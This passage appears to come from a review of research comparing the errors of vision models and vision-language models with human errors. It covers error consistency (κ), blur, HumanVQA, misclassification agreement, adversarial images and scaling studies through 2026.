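Blurring closed more than half the gap between this model and the human–human level. κ also rose for almost all the other models tested, including ResNet, SWSL and Noisy Student, though too much blur lowered it again. Training on blurred images seems to help less. In earlier work by Jang and Tong, κ stayed well below 0.2 for networks trained that way. Wolff and colleagues suggest that such training makes a network more robust to blur, which changes its errors.

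Blur should make a network's errors more human-like because the eye and the first stages of visual processing act roughly like a blur when people see an image for only 200 milliseconds. A contrast sensitivity function is a graph of how sensitive people are to light and dark stripes of different widths. The less contrast they need to see the stripes, the more sensitive they are. People are most sensitive to stripes of medium width when they have plenty of time, but the peak shifts towards wider stripes when a pattern appears only briefly.

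Wolff and colleagues used measurements from 1979 to calculate this function for a 200-millisecond image. The blur that best approximates it had a standard deviation of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that gave the highest κ. When they applied the function itself as a filter, κ was 0.365.

That last result is the most convincing, because nobody had adjusted the filter to the human answers. The researchers chose the best blur by testing several strengths on the same answers, so its 0.37 may be slightly too high. The fitted filter had over 12,500 adjustable values, and they fitted it to fewer than 12,000 images without holding any back for testing, so its extra 0.01 is not good evidence that it is better.

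These results also suggest a simpler explanation for the score of Imagen, a generative model trained to create images from text descriptions. In 2023, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos used it as a classifier by checking which category name best helped it remove noise from a picture. It reached a κ of 0.31, a record at the time. They speculated that the noise in its training or its generative objective might be responsible. The possible role of the generative objective attracted interest because vision scientists have long debated whether the brain recognises things using an internal model of how images arise.

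But Imagen shrinks each picture from 224×224 to 64×64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail. OpenCLIP never learned to generate images, yet it reached a κ of 0.35 when Wolff and colleagues shrank its images in the same way. Their results for shape bias are similar. Jaini and colleagues had raised a ResNet-50's shape bias to 0.78 by training it with the kind of noise used for Imagen, but an ordinary ResNet-101 reached 0.80 on blurred images without extra training. Imagen's κ is therefore poor evidence that a generative objective helps. Wolff and colleagues did not test Imagen without the shrinking, though, so the objective may still have contributed.

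Blur also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, exactly the human average, and this alone raises κ. To check how much this matters, we can use the copied share, the proportion of a person's outcomes that a model would have to copy to reach its κ. Calculated from the overall averages, the copied share rises from 0.26 to 0.37 with people as the reference and from 0.31 to 0.37 with the model as the reference. The change in accuracy therefore seems to explain only part of the improvement in κ. A proper check would repeat the calculation for each of the benchmark's 46 conditions, where human and model accuracies may differ more than they do overall.

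Firestone's first recommendation works well here, because a simple limit on the input removed much of a difference that researchers had attributed to how networks process images. It may not work for every model or measure, since retina-like sampling did not significantly help Inception-v3 in Rajalingham and colleagues' tests.

Differences in fine detail also can't explain the whole gap. In the presentation-time experiment, people and networks saw the same blurred images, and the blur was twice as wide, so neither had much fine detail to use. People who saw these images for 267 milliseconds were right on 87% of them, and the newer networks were right on 83%, but people still agreed with one another more than with the networks.

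### Answering questions about images

When the task is to answer questions about images, it also matters whether observers know the question while they look. A dual encoder processes the image without the question, so the question can't guide what it extracts, whereas an autoregressive model processes the two together. *HumanVQA*, by Kang, Wang and colleagues, tests whether these models make the same errors as people in comparable situations.

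Kang and colleagues took 96 questions from each of ten existing benchmarks, 960 in total, and reduced each to two possible answers. They varied how long participants saw each image and whether participants read the question first. A mask followed every image. The last column shows how well one participant agreed with the majority of the others.

| Condition | Image shown for | Question first shown | Human accuracy | κ with other people |
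|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | after the image | 66.9% | 0.37 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | before the image | 68.7% | 0.39 |
| Free viewing | as long as wanted | after the image | 75.8% | 0.51 |
| Guided search | as long as wanted | before the image | 81.0% | 0.63 |

The study had 153 participants. The figures in the table come from 100 of them, who took part online. Another 20 came to a laboratory, and 33 answered some of the questions with their original answer options. The 20 models were six dual encoders and 14 autoregressive models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna.

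Human accuracy varied by 14 points between the hardest and easiest viewing conditions, and by 24 points on one benchmark, RealWorldQA. Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points when people could take their time, but only 1.8 when they glimpsed the image. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people who had glimpsed the image, but only six beat people in guided search.

Published human scores can be even higher. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published figure is 98.95%, but people in guided search scored 60.6%. On Winoground, which asks people to match images with captions, the two figures were within two points of each other. The V\* gap probably has more to do with the display than with "anthropofabulation", the term *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses for judging nonhuman performance against an exaggerated idea of human ability. Images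 in *HumanVQA* were at most 6.7 inches wide, and people could not zoom in, so some targets may have been too small to make out. If so, the 60.6% score underestimates people's competence.

### Which viewers the models resemble

For each model, Kang and colleagues looked for the viewing condition in which the human consensus best matched the model's errors. Five of the six dual encoders best matched people who had glimpsed the image before reading the question, and the sixth best matched the cued glimpse. Of the 14 autoregressive models, eight best matched guided search, three best matched free viewing, and the three least accurate best matched one of the brief conditions.

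These resemblances are weak. The best κ was about 0.4, compared with 0.63 for a person in guided search. SigLIP, a dual encoder, matched the glimpse consensus best, but with a κ of only about 0.13, while individual people reached 0.37. The differences between conditions are also small, since a difference of 0.05 in κ corresponds to roughly 5–20 of the 960 questions.

Lucky guesses help to explain the low values. With two options, a guess is right half the time. If people in the glimpse condition either knew the answer or guessed, their accuracy of 66.9% means that they knew it only about a third of the time. On the other trials, luck decided whether they were right, and a model could match those outcomes only by chance.

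Accuracy could also explain why the two kinds of model match different viewers. Every dual encoder was less accurate (57–64%) than every autoregressive model (66–94%). A weak model might resemble people who had only a glimpse simply because both fail often. Kang and colleagues tested this in two ways.

First, they divided the questions into five groups by how hard people found them and shuffled each model's right and wrong answers within each group. This preserved the model's accuracy and its tendency to fail on harder questions, but removed any finer resemblance to people. After shuffling, every model resembled people who had a glimpse more than people who used guided search. Before shuffling, nine of the 14 autoregressive models, including all the strongest, had been closer to guided search than their accuracy and the questions' difficulty could explain. Only one dual encoder had been closer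 to the glimpse than its shuffled versions were. The other dual encoders resembled people who had a glimpse about as much as their accuracy would predict.

Second, they paired dual encoders with strong autoregressive models and removed questions that only the autoregressive model had answered correctly, until the two were about equally accurate. Guided search was then never the best match for the dual encoder, but it was still the best match for the autoregressive model in six of 16 pairs. Choosing questions by the models' own answers can distort their errors, so this is weaker evidence than a new experiment. In the reverse test, the researchers selected questions on which LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker autoregressive model, was right 88% of the time. Its best match moved from the glimpse to guided search in 19 of 20 runs, which also suggests that accuracy matters.

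They also checked whether the models could have relied on the wording of the questions. Without the image, accuracy fell to 49–60%, close to chance. On the questions that each model got wrong without the image, the two kinds of model still differed in the same way.

The best match of any single model is uncertain. When Kang and colleagues resampled the questions, only five of the 20 models kept the same best match at least 80% of the time. People also agreed with each other less after a glimpse, so their consensus in that condition is less reliable. After a rough correction for this, only four of the 14 autoregressive models still best matched guided search. In a statistical model that allowed for accuracy, the difference between the two kinds of model was only just significant (p = 0.048). The evidence supports the modest claim that the strongest autoregressive models tend somewhat to fail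 on the same questions as people who can take their time, and that accuracy alone does not explain this overlap.

Limiting a model's input did not simply make it answer like a person who had only glimpsed the image. When Kang and colleagues reduced the image detail available to Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, until its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%, its best match shifted to people who viewed the images freely. The researchers also asked 12 models to predict what someone would answer after a brief glimpse, for example 80 milliseconds. The models changed 9–60% of their answers but came no closer to matching the answers of the people they were asked to imitate.

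### Questions that people find easy

For 518 of the 960 questions, at least 85% of the participants in guided search answered correctly. Kang and colleagues checked how the 11 strongest autoregressive models, those with at least 72% accuracy, did on these 518. Of these, 261 were answered correctly by all 11 models and only two were answered incorrectly by nine or more, so very few questions were easy for people but hard for strong models in general.

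Individual models still missed questions that people answered correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 28 of the questions that the guided-search consensus got right, and most models missed many more. But one strong model's failure on an easy question only weakly predicted whether the others would fail on it. Older networks, by contrast, also misclassified most of the images in ImageNet-A, which were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them.

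All 11 strong models also correctly answered 18 questions that at most half the people in guided search got right. Nine of these questions came from V\*.

### A standard way to test people

Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard condition for comparing people with vision-language models. Participants read the question first and then look at the image for as long as they like. Of the four conditions, this is the closest to how researchers test models, and it produces the most agreement between people. The resulting human score is a reference point and shouldn't be treated as the best people can do. Brief exposures remain useful for finding out what kinds of errors a model makes.

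People and models should also get the same questions, answer options and scoring. When Kang and colleagues restored the original options of 192 questions, human accuracy fell by 16–21 points. Most of this drop probably came from fewer lucky guesses, since most of them originally had more than two options. The difference in accuracy between a glimpse and guided search stayed about the same.

If a question depends on small details, people should be able to zoom in or see the image at full resolution. If they can't, researchers should state that the display limited the human score. Researchers should also report how long the image was visible, when people read the question, the image's size and resolution, the viewing distance, the answer format, how many people answered each question, and how well they agreed.

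## Comparing which wrong answer is given

If a person mistakes a wolf for a dog, a network that also gets it wrong might say "dog" or "teapot". Error consistency (κ) treats these two cases alike, so researchers have to compare the actual wrong answers to test whether networks make mistakes that no person would make.

*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a multiple-choice exam. Two students who fail the same questions may have found the same material hard. If they also choose the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, or the wording of the questions may have misled them both.

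### Misclassification agreement and class-level comparison

Misclassification agreement uses only the items that both observers get wrong and measures how often they give the same wrong label. Like κ, it corrects for chance:

misclassification agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of these joint errors on which the two observers give the same label. To calculate "expected", the researcher multiplies, for each label, the share of joint errors on which one observer uses it by the share on which the other does, then adds up the products.

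Suppose a person and a network each see the same 100 photographs of wolves and choose from a long list of animals and objects. Both are right on 70 photographs and both are wrong on 24, and each makes three errors that the other doesn't. They match on 94 photographs, so κ is 0.85. These are their answers to the 24 photographs that both got wrong:

| | Network: "dog" | Network: "teapot" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
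| Person: "dog" | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Person: "bear" | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 6 | 18 | 24 |

The network misclassifies almost exactly the same wolf images as the person, but it usually labels them "teapot". The two give the same wrong label on 6 of the 24 images that both get wrong, or 0.25. "Dog" is the only wrong label that both use. The person gives it to 16 of these images and the network to 6, so the agreement expected by chance is 16/24 × 6/24 = 0.17. After correcting for chance, misclassification agreement is only 0.10.

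Misclassification agreement is often much less certain than κ on the same images, because an accurate network leaves few images that both observers get wrong. It also requires at least three possible answers. With only two, as in *HumanVQA*, observers who are both wrong must give the same wrong answer. A high value does not always mean that two observers see individual images in the same way. If both call every missed wolf a dog and every missed car a truck, misclassification agreement is 1, although they may share only a sense of which categories look alike.

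Xu and colleagues also propose a category-level comparison, which does not require the observers to see the same images. For each true category, it calculates the share of each observer's wrong answers that goes to each label. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then measures how far apart the two sets of shares are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no labels in common). If one observer splits its wrong answers for wolves equally between "dog" and "bear" and the other between "dog" and "teapot", the divergence is 0.5. The overall figure combines all the categories, giving more weight to those with more errors.

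This method resembles the older practice of comparing confusion matrices, but it leaves out correct answers because they would make any two accurate observers look alike. Researchers can apply it to old studies that published only confusion matrices. Like comparing full confusion matrices, it can miss disagreements about individual images.

### From mild to severe distortion

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used these measures to check whether the models that err most like people change as images get harder. They reanalysed 14 of the 17 experiments in the model-vs-human benchmark. The strength settings of different distortions are not comparable, since nobody can say how much blur equals a given loss of contrast. The researchers therefore scored each of 65 distorted conditions by how much it lowered human accuracy:

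difficulty score = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

The logit of an accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. On undistorted images, the mean logit was 2.14 (an accuracy of about 89%) and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that reduced everyone to 70% accuracy would have a score of about −4.6, meaning 4.6 standard deviations below that mean. A clustering method then sorted the conditions into four ranges.

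| Range | Human accuracy | Agreement between people | Most human-like models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | As on undistorted images, or nearly | Too few errors to say much about wrong labels | Not ranked |
| Near | Moderately lower | Similar κ for most distortions, and fairly high agreement on wrong labels | Vision-language models and convolutional networks |
| Far | Much lower | Lower κ, and an even larger drop in agreement on wrong labels | Vision-language models and vision transformers |
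| Extreme | At chance (about 6%) | Almost none | Left out |

The 31 models were convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models (versions of CLIP and a related model, BLIP). Xu and colleagues averaged each model's κ and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. In the near range, vision transformers scored significantly lower than the other two groups, although they were often more accurate. In the far range, vision transformers scored about the same as the vision-language models, and convolutional networks scored lowest.

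Part of this reversal may come from unequal accuracy, which limits κ. For example, convolutional networks performed poorly under strong blur, and their κ with people approached zero. But their misclassification agreement was also very low throughout the far range, and unequal accuracy does not limit that measure in the same way. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of design, because the vision-language models had learned from captions and much larger datasets, and the transformer group included EfficientNet, a convolutional network.

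Under mild distortion, several models came close to the human–human level of misclassification agreement. All three groups did well on images whose contrast the experimenters had equalised across coarse and fine detail. The researchers suggest that a mild distortion often creates a "false lead" by hiding the true category while pointing to a particular wrong one, and that models are sometimes misled by the same false leads as people. Severe distortions create fewer false leads. On very low-contrast images, people and models still tended to fail on the same images but gave different wrong labels, much as in the wolf example.

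When both measures are considered, agreement between people remained higher than that of every model in both ranges. The size of the gap is uncertain because only four people saw each condition.

People's confusions seem to depend more on how hard an image is than on the kind of distortion. In the category-level comparison, conditions of similar difficulty resembled one another more (d = −0.60, where negative values mean greater similarity within groups) than conditions with the same kind of distortion did (d = −0.16). Some of the similarity among easy conditions may be due to chance, since people made few errors there. Even so, averaging over all strengths of a distortion can hide real changes in the errors people make.

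### Confusions that run in one direction

An observer may often mistake cats for dogs but rarely mistake dogs for cats. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) measures this asymmetry in about 83,000 human answers to distorted photographs and in the answers of convolutional networks. The 16 categories form 120 pairs. The breadth of the asymmetry is the share of these pairs in which one mistake is more common than the reverse, and its strength is the average difference between the two error rates in those pairs. If an observer calls 20% of cats dogs and 6% of dogs cats, the difference for that pair is 0.14.

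| Observers | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.042 |
| All networks combined | 0.54 | 0.141 |
| Networks trained on one kind of distortion | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on several kinds of noise | 0.58 | 0.025 |

People had slight biases in many pairs, while networks had strong biases in fewer pairs. The standard networks were about as accurate as people, so unequal accuracy does not explain the difference. Training on distorted images could remove the strong biases but did not produce the slight, widespread biases seen in people.

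The difference in strength is more reliable than the difference in breadth. It holds for each participant separately, with individual averages of 0.024–0.043, compared with 0.121–0.154 for standard networks and those with more general training on distorted images. Breadth depends on the amount of data, because even one extra error in one direction makes a pair count as unequal, so individual people had lower breadth than people pooled together.

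The networks' wrong answers came mainly from about five categories, compared with six for people. Their most common wrong answer changed from one distortion to another, so they were not simply defaulting to one answer when uncertain. Some of this concentration could come from how testers convert a network's 1,000 categories into 16, which Qian and colleagues found can bias a network toward certain answers. The conversion cannot explain all of it, because Caglar and colleagues also found concentrated errors in three networks that used the original 1,000 categories.

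Models with a high κ did not necessarily confuse categories the way people do. Caglar and colleagues selected models with high error consistency, including CLIP and SWSL, and pooled the answers across distortion strengths. Breadth was 0.50 for these models and 0.92 for people. A system that tends to fail on the same images as people may therefore still concentrate its errors on a few wrong answers. Nobody has collected matching human data for more than 16 categories, so it is unclear whether people's confusions would be as evenly spread among hundreds of options.

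### When people disagree about the label

All these measures assume that one label is correct. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) instead recorded how often people gave each answer to each image. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 answers to 10,000 photographs (32×32 pixels) in ten categories, or about 51 per photograph. Participants had no time limit. If 40 people say "cat" and 11 say "dog", the dataset keeps both numbers.

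A network's probabilities can then be compared with the human shares even when its top answer is correct. For example, a network might give "cat" nearly all its probability where a fifth of people say "dog", or its second choice might be "truck". Peterson and colleagues scored networks with cross-entropy, a penalty that grows when a network gives low probability to answers that people chose. For one VGG network, the penalty was 0.71 after ordinary training. Further training on single correct labels reduced it to 0.54, while further training on the human shares instead reduced it to 0.34. Training on the average human shares for each category, rather than the shares for each photograph, gave 0.42. People's doubts therefore depend on the particular photograph, and a network can learn some of this variation.

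A photograph can have the same shares whether everyone is unsure about it or people split into two confident groups. Each participant saw only 200 photographs, so the data describe the participants as a whole better than any individual.

### Guessing a network's answer to an adversarial image

Adversarial images, such as subtly altered photographs and meaningless patterns that networks confidently label, are the usual evidence that machine errors are alien.

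Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out what the network "saw". They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. In one version, participants simply chose the best label themselves. About 1,600 people took part in the eight experiments. The average agreement in the table comes mostly from a reanalysis by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

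| Task | Chance | Average agreement with the network | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 50% | 74% | 98% |
| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 50% | 62% | 91% |
| Patterns: guess the network's label from 48 | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Patterns: choose the best label from 48 | 2% | 10% | 90% |
| Coloured static: match a label to one of 8 images | 12.5% | 29% | 81% |
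| Altered handwritten digits: choose from 9 | 11% | 16% | 89% |
| Photographs with an altered corner: two labels | 50% | 73% | 87% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces: two labels | 50% | 60% | 83% |

The last column, which Zhou and Firestone emphasised, makes agreement look much stronger than it was. With 48 labels and 48 images, a participant needed only two matches to count as above chance, and half of those with a single match counted too. About 45% of participants would have counted as above chance if they had all guessed at random. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the network on as many as half the images.

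Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments to find out what the remaining agreement depended on. In the first, 200 people saw ten of the patterns, each with four possible labels. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other labels also fit the pattern, this fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected by chance. For example, the network called one pattern with a glowing orange curve a volcano, but "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" also fit it.

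Agreement between people and the network also depended on the choice of image. For the same ten categories, agreement was well above chance for the patterns that looked most like the category and below chance for those that looked least like it, although the network was equally confident about both. With newly made static images, people agreed with the network no more often than chance, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image. Choosing images that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike did not improve agreement with people either. Two networks agreed on these images more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the other labels were plausible.

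In these harder tests, the experimenters picked wrong labels that resembled the images. Such labels can push agreement below the 25% expected by chance, so chance is not a neutral baseline. Still, the network had chosen its label from 1,000 options with over 99% confidence, so the features that determined its choice did not lead people to the same label.

People can therefore often pick out a network's label when a colour or shape in the image suits that label but not the alternatives. They cannot reliably do so when several labels fit equally well, and some images contain no useful cues. Zhou and Firestone doubt that participants recognised most of the pictures. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one, but a network that has to pick a label cannot express that difference. The 2019 journal version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* is also more cautious,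 concluding that this challenge to human–machine similarity "may not be as simple as it appears".

The participants also knew that the machine had given surprising answers, so the experiments tested whether people can guess a network's wrong answer, not whether they can predict that it will fail.

### Small changes that influence people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether changes that mislead networks also affect what people see. They showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, each followed by a mask, and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. Some photographs had changes that pushed networks towards the wrong category. Control photographs had the same changes added upside down, so they spoiled the picture about as much but no longer matched its content.

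The changes led people to make more errors. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), by several of the same researchers, reports an error rate 4–9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down changes (95% interval) in an experiment with this design and 38 participants. However, the changes were fairly large, at up to 32 of 256 brightness levels, and may have covered up useful parts of the picture. Even with unlimited time, people made more errors on altered photographs of cats and dogs (13.5% compared with 8.9%).

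Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran three experiments, each with about 390 people, using smaller changes of 2 to 16 levels. Participants could look at two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they wanted before choosing which looked more like, for example, a cat. They chose the version that networks favoured about 54–56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The most convincing experiment used two versions of photographs that showed neither of the categories being tested. For example, one version might push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People tended to choose the first when asked which looked more like a cat, and the second when asked which looked more like a truck. They cannot simply have been choosing the clearer picture, because their choices from the same pair changed with the question.

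The effect was far weaker on people than on networks. With changes of only two levels, people chose as predicted on 52% of trials in this experiment, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to make the images. When people had to classify a single altered photograph, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. People and networks are thus both somewhat sensitive to the same faint patterns, but only networks regularly change their answer because of them.

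### Networks trained to resist adversarial changes

Adversarially trained networks might give more human-like answers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,008 computer-generated images on which two such networks confidently disagreed. For example, one network labelled an image a lion and the other labelled it a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit, and each image received ten answers. The images have no official correct label, so the study compares only which answer each observer gives.

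On images designed to make each network disagree with another, the four networks matched individual people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0–86.8% of the time. The design forces the networks to average 50%, because whenever two networks give opposite answers, exactly one agrees with the person. It is still informative that no network did clearly better than the others, because a much more human-like network would have.

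A fairer comparison is with 17 other adversarially trained networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap might be smaller on ordinary photographs, since Reznik and colleagues searched specifically for images on which networks of this kind disagree.

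## Testing whether larger and more accurate models err more like people

Vision models have become much larger and more accurate since the first comparisons in 2020. If their errors have also become more human-like, κ between models and people should have risen towards the human–human level. A rise alone would not prove this, because the highest possible κ also depends on how close a model's accuracy is to people's. Models about as accurate as people would therefore give the best evidence of convergence. The rise should also appear on several tasks, because a model could err like people on silhouettes but not on noisy photographs.

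### Larger models on the 2021 benchmark

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* lists the scores of three large models on the model-vs-human benchmark, where CLIP had reached a κ of 0.281 in 2021. One of them, ViT-22B, is a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The last two columns give the copied share, which allows for differences in accuracy. These figures are rough because they are calculated from the overall averages alone.

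| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people | Copied share, people as reference | Copied share, model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | 71% | 0.281 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 80% | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| OpenCLIP | 78% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Imagen | 71% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| People | 72% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

ViT-22B is far larger than OpenCLIP but has a slightly lower κ. It also has a much higher shape bias (0.87 compared with 0.60), so a more human-like preference for shape did not lead to more human-like errors. Its high accuracy may lower its κ slightly. With the model as the reference, the copied shares of all four models lie between 0.28 and 0.31. With people as the reference, ViT-22B and OpenCLIP both have lower copied shares than the original CLIP.

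The models' errors therefore barely became more human-like over this period, although accuracy rose by up to nine percentage points. Only Imagen scored clearly above CLIP, and much of its advantage probably comes from shrinking its images. That advantage is no larger than the difference between the benchmark's two versions of ResNet-50.

### Separating the effects of data and model size

These models differ in size, training data and training objective, so we cannot tell from their scores which of these matters. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided this problem by training more than 600 networks themselves. They varied the design, the number of parameters and the number of training images, from one image per category to all of ImageNet or a similar collection.

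Gokce and Schrimpf measured human-like behaviour by correlating each network's pattern of confusions with that of primates on 240 images from the 2018 comparison of people, monkeys and networks. This score kept rising as training used more computation, and the curve they fitted to it approaches a perfect 1, but the networks' score for predicting the activity of neurons levelled off at about 0.48.

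The behavioural curve rises very slowly. Its gap from a perfect score of 1 shrinks in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.06, so halving the gap takes roughly 100,000 times as much computation. The perfect score is an extrapolation far beyond anything the researchers tested.

Adding training data helped more than adding parameters. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that, for the best average score across behaviour and brain activity, ten times as much computation should go towards about five times as many training images and only twice as many parameters. Networks trained on photographs of places scored below the trend for networks trained on general image collections, and training on handwritten digits hardly helped.

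Part of the rise in behavioural similarity probably reflects networks learning to recognise objects at all, since the weakest had seen only one photograph per category. Fully trained networks do not show the same pattern. Qian and colleagues tested 13 models trained on larger or more varied datasets, including CLIP and Noisy Student. These models' average decision variable correlation with monkeys was 0.24, compared with 0.29 for networks trained only on ImageNet. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) also describes a growing mismatch between the decisions of networks and people as networks have improved on ImageNet.

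These findings are compatible if similarity rises while a network learns the task and then levels off or falls as the network becomes more accurate. But the measures differ too much to establish this. Qian and colleagues' result for models with richer training data is based on brain recordings from monkeys, and the 2024 behavioural score is a correlation on one small set of images. Neither result uses κ between models and individual people.

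The effect of the training objective is harder to isolate. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compared models with eight sets of recordings from human and monkey brains. Models that learned from captions, such as CLIP, and models that learned from unlabelled images, such as DINOv2, predicted brain activity about equally well. Differences between model designs also shrank with more training, but scores levelled off for every kind of recording. Models that predict brain activity equally well can still fail on different images.

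### New distortions on which models match or beat people

Models trained on billions of web images have probably seen plenty of blurred and noisy pictures, so a high score on the older distortions may reflect familiarity. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web. They applied each at five strengths to photographs in 16 categories and tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

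In a laboratory, nineteen students each classified 600 of the images. Each image stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, and the participant then had two seconds to choose a category. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small photographs of similar colour replace parts of the picture | 51% | 58% | 54% |
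| Glitched: parts of the picture and its colours shift sideways | 71% | 79% | 78% |
| Vertical lines: short coloured strokes replace the picture | 44% | 55% | 58% |
| Geometric shapes: shapes cover most of the object | 34% | 40% | 81% |
| Stickers: patches of other photographs cover most of the object | 29% | 36% | 53% |
| Luminance checkerboard: alternate squares become lighter or darker | 53% | 63% | 99% |

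In earlier comparisons, people usually handled unfamiliar distortions better than models did. Here, the best models roughly matched the best people on three distortions and easily beat them on the other three.

κ between models and people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, although the main text gives the range as 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues point out that older models had similar values on older images. They conclude that models have improved without becoming more human-like, and that better performance now indicates less human-like vision.

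The κ values only weakly support that conclusion. Each image received only one human answer, so there is no κ between people to compare them with. The difference in accuracy between people and models also limits how high κ can be. On the checkerboard images, κ between an average person and a model with 99% accuracy cannot exceed about 0.03, even if the person also gets wrong every image the model gets wrong. On the geometric shapes, the limit for the best model is about 0.22.

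How images are combined may push κ in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues describe comparing each model with a single list of all the human answers. If that list mixes weak and strong distortions, κ will be higher than on the model-vs-human benchmark, which averages separate κ values. Similar ranges on the two benchmarks therefore do not show that error consistency has stayed the same.

What the models can still recognise is better evidence that they use non-human strategies. The stickers hide between 66% and 92% of the object, yet some models recognise it more accurately than people do, probably by using what remains of the background. In another test, Li and colleagues gave one model extra training on 336,000 pictures with the same distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, compared with 55% for the best people. The distorted images therefore contain a lot of information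 that people do not use, at least without similar practice.

### Silhouettes and the models of 2026

The strongest evidence for human-like errors comes from *More Accurate, Less Human*, an August 2026 study by Athreya and Malladi. They tested 45 models on 80 of the 160 silhouettes from the 2020 comparison and used the original answers of ten people. Fifteen of the models were image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers. Athreya and Malladi used the other 80 silhouettes to fit a simple classifier to each encoder. The other 30 models were language models that accept images, and they answered in words.

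The average person recognised 72% of the silhouettes, and κ between two people averaged 0.489. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the average person. Four of them also had a κ with people that reached this human average, while the median κ for the other 30 was 78% of it. The table shows some of the models.

| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 0.489 |
| ResNet-50 | 74% | 0.315 |
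| CLIP | 75% | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 84% | 0.365 |
| DINOv2 | 80% | 0.441 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.478 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85% | 0.493 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 0.431 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 0.329 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 0.389 |

Most of these models are within about ten points of people in accuracy, so unequal accuracy limits κ much less than it did in 2020. When Athreya and Malladi compared each participant with the other nine, κ averaged 0.487, almost the same as between pairs of participants, so comparing models with a group instead of individuals doesn't explain the models' high scores. The most typical participant reached 0.616, so Opus 4.6 is within the human range.

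With only 80 images, however, the scores are imprecise. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.71 for Opus 4.6, which includes the human–human level. The highest of 45 scores is also likely to be partly due to luck.

Newer models did not consistently have a higher κ. Opus 4.7 is the direct successor of Opus 4.6 and slightly more accurate, but its κ is 0.26 lower. About ten different answers would be enough to cause such a drop. Among the GPT models, κ mostly rose, from 0.470 for GPT-5 to 0.510 for GPT-5.5. Since the developers don't disclose the models' size or training data, we can't tell what caused any of these changes.

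The training objective alone does not determine how human-like the encoders' errors are. Four encoders learned to match images with text, but their κ ranged from 0.216 to 0.453. DINOv2 learned without any text and reached 0.441. The two encoders with the lowest κ, BEiT and MAE, learned by filling in hidden parts of images, but their accuracy was below 40%, which limits κ to about 0.4. The encoders also differ in their training data, so even a consistent difference between objectives would be hard to interpret.

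The silhouettes and the human answers have been online for years, and some models may have trained on them. Memorising the correct labels would probably lower κ, because it would help a model classify silhouettes that most people get wrong. Only memorising the human answers would be likely to raise κ.

Silhouettes are also an unusually favourable test. In 2020, more accurate networks already agreed more with people on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or cue-conflict images. A silhouette has no colour or surface texture, so a model cannot rely on those cues where people would not.

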